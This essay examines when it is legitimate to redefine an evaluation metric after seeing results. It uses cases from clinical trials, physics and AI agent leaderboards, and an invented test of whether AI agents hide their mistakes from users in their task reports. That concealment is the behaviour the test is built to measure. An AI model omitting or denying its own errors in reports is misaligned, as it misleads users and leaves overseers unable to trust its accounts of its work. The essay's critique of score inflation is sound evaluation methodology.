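None of this shows whether OpenAI held GPT-6.2 to the standard that GPT-6.1 failed. The release is consistent with GPT-6.2 being better aligned, with OpenAI lowering the standard, and with OpenAI changing the tests. If OpenAI published the pass marks and GPT-6.1's scores beside those of the models released before and after it, readers could check whether the standard had changed.

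## Criteria for judging a redefinition

If OpenAI published its pass marks and they differed between GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2, readers would still have to decide whether the change was legitimate. That depends on whether the new metric measures the construct better than the old one, and whether the people who chose it already knew the results.

| | Chosen without knowing the results | Chosen knowing the results |
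|---|---|---|
| Better metric | A correction, and the new result is a full test of the claim | A correction, but a weaker test until there is a fresh run |
| Worse metric | An honest mistake that someone should fix | Neither the number nor the verdict is reliable, and this may be moving the goalposts |

Disputes over redefinitions often stall because the two sides are arguing about different dimensions of the table. The team argues that the fault was real (the rows), while critics argue that nobody would have looked for it if the score had been good (the columns). Both can be right, in which case the redefinition belongs in the top right of the table. In Lakens's terms, correcting the fault raises validity but lowers severity, so the team needs a fresh run before it relies on the new result.

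*Belimumab or anifrolumab for systemic lupus erythematosus?* describes a change of primary outcome between two trials of the lupus drug anifrolumab. The first trial, TULIP-1, found no significant difference from placebo on its primary outcome, a composite score called SRI-4. The researchers then amended a rule about patients who took certain painkillers, which improved the results on every outcome, but the primary one was still not significant. On a different composite score, BICLA, 46% of patients responded on the drug and 30% on placebo. The researchers made BICLA the primary outcome of a twin trial, TULIP-2, before unblinding it. TULIP-2 met its new primary outcome, with 47.8% of patients responding on the drug and 31.5% on placebo.

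The gap was about 16 points in both trials, but TULIP-2 is much better evidence because nobody could have chosen BICLA based on its results in that trial. TULIP-2's success does not make TULIP-1 a success on SRI-4. As *Cutaneous efficacy and glucocorticoid-sparing effects of anifrolumab in systemic lupus erythematosus* notes, the two scores define response and treatment failure differently.

Evaluators sometimes have to run the models again to calculate the new score, as METR did when it changed its tasks. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of benchmarks that test decisions under written policies, gives the example of restoring missing text to a question. Even when evaluators can rescore saved responses, they can't treat the result as an untouched test, because they already know how those responses scored under the old definition.

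### Does it matter how someone found the fault?

A team might object that a fault is real no matter how anyone found it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) quotes John Maynard Keynes, who similarly called the special value of prediction in science "altogether imaginary".

The objection is right about the correction itself. During the solar eclipse of 1919, astronomers photographed stars near the sun to test Einstein's theory of gravity. Two sets of photographs supported the theory and a third seemed to refute it. The astronomers rejected the third because the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo defends this decision because evidence of the damage counts regardless of the result the astronomers hoped for. The philosopher Robert Hudson has argued that there was good reason to doubt that the third set was unreliable. This dispute is properly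 about the state of the equipment.

The objection fails for claims that depend on the corrected score. Whether a crashed agent wrote a report is a matter of fact, but "the new model is more honest than the old one" depends on every fault in the test, including those nobody looked for. If readers know that the team started looking for faults after a bad score and stopped after a good one, they have reason to suspect that other faults remain and that most of them inflate the model's score.

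How a correction came about matters more when many corrections were possible. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher, one person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the jumbled sequence, and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another person names the same 100 outcomes before any toss and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust only the second person's forecast of the last toss. Marc Lange replied that if the 99 tosses had alternated between heads and tails, people would trust both forecasts about equally. A wrong sign in a plan has only one fix, so it hardly matters when someone noticed it, but an exclusion rule can take dozens of forms, so readers need to know whether the team chose one before or after seeing its effect.

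### Seven criteria

| Criterion | Rationale | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The reason for the change stands without the results | Otherwise the only argument for the new metric is the score it gives | Necessary |
| The decision-maker is blind to the results | People can't choose a rule for an effect they can't foresee | Evidence only |
| The same rule covers every model and condition | A difference between rules can look like a difference between models | Necessary |
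| The team looks for errors in both directions | Fixing only the errors that hurt a model will raise its score | Necessary if the correction comes from checking individual runs |
| The team still reports the old result | Readers can see what the change did and check earlier claims | Necessary |
| The team discloses the change | Readers can't question a change they don't know about | Necessary |
| The team fixes the new rule for the next run | Fresh data can test a rule that the old data suggested | Necessary if the decision-maker knew the results |

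A redefinition can meet any one of these and still be bad.

A sound reason for choosing a metric doesn't show that a team would have chosen it if the results had been different, because good reasons are easy to find. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, describes a comparison of training methods. COMBO had the best validation score at step 40, but GSPO was about 67% ahead on the highest reward within the full budget of 100 steps. A team could defend using either the step-40 score or the highest reward.

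Blindness helps show that, which is why Evans gave so much weight to what the decision-makers knew. Stanford News (2015) describes a related method, blind analysis, in which a computer alters the data so that scientists don't know their results until they have mostly finished the analysis. An AI evaluator could similarly hide the models' names and scores from whoever decides how to count crashed runs. But a blind choice can still be wrong, because a metric can mislead even if nobody wanted a particular result. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined a program that re-grades saved runs of τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The program recognized one type of file by a single name and misread four files with a closely related name. Their scores fell by 59 to 82 points, and the program reported no error. Someone who knows the results may also choose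 the right metric and confirm it on new data, so blindness is evidence and not a requirement.

A rule that applies to every system can also affect some much more than others. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) tested nine models on an airline customer-service benchmark, using one scaffold built for the benchmark and one general-purpose scaffold. It graded only episodes that formally ended. The general scaffold often closed conversations without formally ending the episode, so HAL graded 98% of the episodes with the specialized scaffold but only 51% with the general one, and recorded the rest as failures. Liu graded the ungraded episodes from the logs, without rerunning any agent. On the 41 tasks that involved the airline's database, the general scaffold's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, which closed a 13-point gap with the specialized scaffold. Most of the gain came from tasks that an agent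 passes by leaving the database unchanged, but the specialized scaffold had already received credit for such passes.

A case from physics shows why it is important to look for errors in both directions. In 2011 the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. The physicists found this so implausible that they kept checking their equipment, and they discovered two faults. The physicist Strassler quotes their statement that the faults could change the travel time in opposite directions. According to Physics World, the worse fault, a badly connected cable, would by itself have caused a much larger error than the one they observed. If they had corrected only for the cable, the neutrinos would have looked too slow. After they accounted for both faults, the neutrinos' speed did not differ significantly from the speed of light. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity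 with the OPERA detector* (2012) describes a dedicated run in May 2012 to check the corrected result.

Corrections that change some verdicts to pass and others to fail can still spoil a comparison if they are applied to only some of the models. One update to τ²-bench changed the criteria for 14 of its 50 airline tasks. When Liu applied the new criteria to 800 saved runs, 77 verdicts changed, in both directions. The four models' scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, and two models swapped places. Comparing a re-graded model with one still graded under the old criteria would mix two versions of the test.

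Displaying the old result doesn't help if readers mistake it for the current one. Liu found that HAL had counted some model calls twice, so the reported cost was exactly double the correct figure in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. HAL's maintainers confirmed this and added a note within five weeks. But the old costs were still on the leaderboard in early November 2026, so anyone who ranked the agents by cost would get the wrong order.

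Even a rule that the team fixes in advance can fail. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) studied effects that they knew did not exist. In one task, models had to pick out AI-generated peer reviews from a set written in 2020, before such tools were widely available. The researchers tried 11 setups, varying the prompt and other settings, and counted a setup as hacked if it produced a false effect of at least three percentage points. They then registered the setups and waited for the next eligible model. Six of the seven setups that were hacked on the previous model did not produce a false effect on the new one. This is good evidence for fresh runs, but across 20 models, a little over a quarter of the false effects survived the move to the next model. A prompt that biases one model may also bias the next, so a team still needs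 a good reason for its rule, even if it tests the rule again on a new model.

### Motive and disclosure

Readers can apply these criteria, and call a result weak, without deciding whether a team acted in bad faith. Robert MacCoun and Saul Perlmutter, who made the case for blind analysis, write that biases of this kind "can be conscious or unconscious" (quoted in Inside Higher Ed). Suppose one team sincerely believes in its new exclusion rule and another picked the same rule to flatter its model. If both would have kept the old rule after a good score, their results are equally weak evidence. Both teams can remedy this with a fresh run, which tests the rule regardless of why they chose it.

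Disclosure matters because undisclosed changes are common. Healio's *Changes to primary endpoints of phase 3 cancer trials common* (2023) describes a study in which about 19% of cancer trials had changed their primary outcome, and more than 70% of those did not disclose the change in the paper. In AI evaluation, *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular code repositories for training and testing agents and found that none reported the number of failed or skipped runs beside the main score. Applying different reporting rules to the same saved outputs changed scores by as much as 20.9 points.

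Hiding the order of events is misleading even if every number is correct. *State of the field*, a paper on why prediction matters in science, considers a researcher who gathers data and then pretends to have predicted them. A natural explanation of why this is wrong is that she claims more support for her theory than she has.

Disclosure does not fix a bad metric, and if a team picked a result for its size, admitting this does not remove the selection bias. Readers may also miss the disclosure. HAL's notes are on its website, so they don't reach people who downloaded the data earlier or copied a score into a paper. As with safety frameworks, announcing that a promise has changed doesn't help people who already relied on it.

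A disclosure is more useful if readers can check it. *Patching the Protocol* (Chen, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a scheduling study whose software crashed after producing 37 pairs of problems. The researchers extended a rule for replacing unusable problems and kept the 37 pairs. They also published a check that anyone can rerun on each pair to test whether the crash affected it. They argue that without such an audit trail, a repair looks the same as tuning the study towards a desired result.

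Chen and colleagues go further and forbid any change to scoring once a study has data, because no check can correct measurements that the software got wrong. That rule seems too strict for AI evaluations that keep full logs. HAL's missing grades were a scoring fault, and Liu could repair them because the logs still contained the agents' actions. In such cases, labeling the new score as a correction and testing it on new runs is enough.

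### One test in three versions

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its AI agents hide their mistakes. Each agent does an office task, then writes a report for the user. A judge compares the report with a log of what the agent did. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) mentions a real test, OverclaimBench, that makes a similar comparison. A run counts as hiding a mistake if the agent made a mistake that appears in the log but not in the report. The developer predicts that its new model will hide mistakes at most half as often as its old one, and runs each model 1,000 times.

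The new model's rate is 15.0%, compared with 18.0% for the old one. The disappointed team reads the runs that the judge flagged and finds that many had crashed before the agent could write a report, so in version 2 it drops all crashed runs, 150 for each model. In version 3, it also narrows the definition to count a run only if the report denies the mistake, not if it merely omits it.

| Version | Old model | New model | Relative fall | 95% confidence interval |
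|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Original | 18.0% (180/1,000) | 15.0% (150/1,000) | 17% | 32% fall to 2% rise |
| 2. No crashed runs | 10.0% (85/850) | 8.0% (68/850) | 20% | 41% fall to 8% rise |
| 3. Denials only, no crashed runs | 4.7% (40/850) | 4.0% (34/850) | 15% | 46% fall to 33% rise |

The developer could now announce that hidden mistakes had fallen from 18% to 4%. Both figures are real, but the first is the old model's score on version 1 and the second is the new model's score on version 3. On version 1, the new model scores 3 points lower than the old one, so the redefinition accounts for the other 11 points of the 14-point fall. On version 3, the new model scores only 0.7 points lower, so the redefinition accounts for 13.3. The redefinition therefore accounts for 79% to 95% of the fall.

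The like-for-like falls are all between 15% and 20%, and chance could explain any of them. On version 2, if the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 850 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 850) = 1.4 percentage points

The 2-point fall is about 1.4 standard errors, and it would have to be about 2 standard errors to be significant. All three intervals in the table include zero improvement, and none includes a fall by half, so the developer's prediction failed on every version.

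### Judging the two changes

The team can justify dropping the crashed runs without referring to the results. An agent that never got to write a report can't have hidden anything in it, whatever the new model scored. The rule is the same for both models and removes the same number of runs from each. But the team already knew the results, and it probably wouldn't have read the logs if the score had been better. It also read only the runs that the judge had flagged, so the unflagged runs didn't get equal scrutiny. The judge may have missed hidden mistakes in those runs, and counting them would raise the rates.

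Excluding crashed runs also leaves a gap in the data. If agents crash more often when a task is going badly, the remaining runs are mostly the easier ones. Depending on how the 150 crashed runs would have ended, the rate of hidden mistakes across all 1,000 runs could be between 8.5% (85 runs) and 23.5% for the old model, and between 6.8% and 21.8% for the new one. It would be better to fix the cause of the crashes and repeat the test. Although version 2 is a better metric, it is a weaker test, so the team should adopt it only provisionally.

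The narrower definition is harder to defend because version 3 excludes every omission, even when the log shows that the agent saw the error and left it out of the report. Such a report misleads users about the work, which is what the test was meant to detect. The team could argue that an agent may leave out a mistake because it never noticed it, and *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* notes that some research ties honesty to what the speaker believes, but that is a reason to exclude only the mistakes the agent didn't notice. Version 3 is a worse measure of hidden mistakes than version 2, and the team chose it knowing the results. It would be useful as a separate measure, under a name such as "false denials".

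The developer would be moving the goalposts if it announced the fall from 18% to 4% as proof of its prediction without mentioning the first result. If it published the whole table but called version 3 its measure of hidden mistakes, it would not be concealing anything, but the metric would still be poor.

A fresh run has to be larger than the original. If the true rates are 10% and 8%, the team needs about 3,200 completed runs per model for an 80% chance of a significant result. False denials are rarer, and detecting a fall from 4.7% to 4.0% would take about 13,000 runs per model. The team should use new tasks and run the old model on them too.

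### The report an honest team would publish

Some researchers already report such changes well. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests whether AI can predict the effects of changes at a company, marks in its results table a criterion that the researchers added after seeing the benchmark results. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, tested his own software, which replaces personal data in a document with placeholders and later restores them. He lists 13 changes he made to the rules after seeing data, and how each affected his software's results. Three improved the results, including one that turned out to be too lenient, while six made them worse and four did neither.

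Such a list doesn't prove that the final rules are fair, since the person who made the changes also wrote the list. Beskorovainyi therefore published a final set of test documents and the rules for scoring them before running anything, and promised to report the outcome whatever it was. He then reported that his software had missed its threshold, correctly restoring 94.6% of Russian names instead of the required 99%.

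The developer in the invented case could publish something like this:

> We predicted that our new model would hide mistakes at most half as often as our old one, but it did not. On the test we had planned, the new model hid mistakes in 15.0% of runs (150 of 1,000) and the old model in 18.0% (180 of 1,000), a difference that chance could explain. Because this result disappointed us, we read the runs that the judge had flagged. In 82 of the new model's and 95 of the old model's, the agent had crashed before it could write a report. We think the test should not count crashed runs. Each model had 150 of them, and without them the rates are 8.0% (68 of 850) and 10.0% (85 of 850), a difference that chance could also explain. We knew the results when we made this change. We have not checked the runs that the judge did not flag, so the true rates may be higher, and we don't know how the crashed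 runs would have ended. We considered counting only reports that denied a mistake outright, but leaving a mistake out also hides it, so we report these denials separately (34 of the new model's completed runs and 40 of the old model's). Rates from different versions of the test should not be compared. We have published all the logs and both sets of scoring code. We will not change the new rule before the next test. For that test, we will repair the fault that caused the crashes and collect 3,200 completed runs from each model on new tasks. People who don't know which model produced a run will check samples of both flagged and unflagged runs. We will publish the result whatever it is. Until then, we do not claim that the new model hides fewer mistakes.
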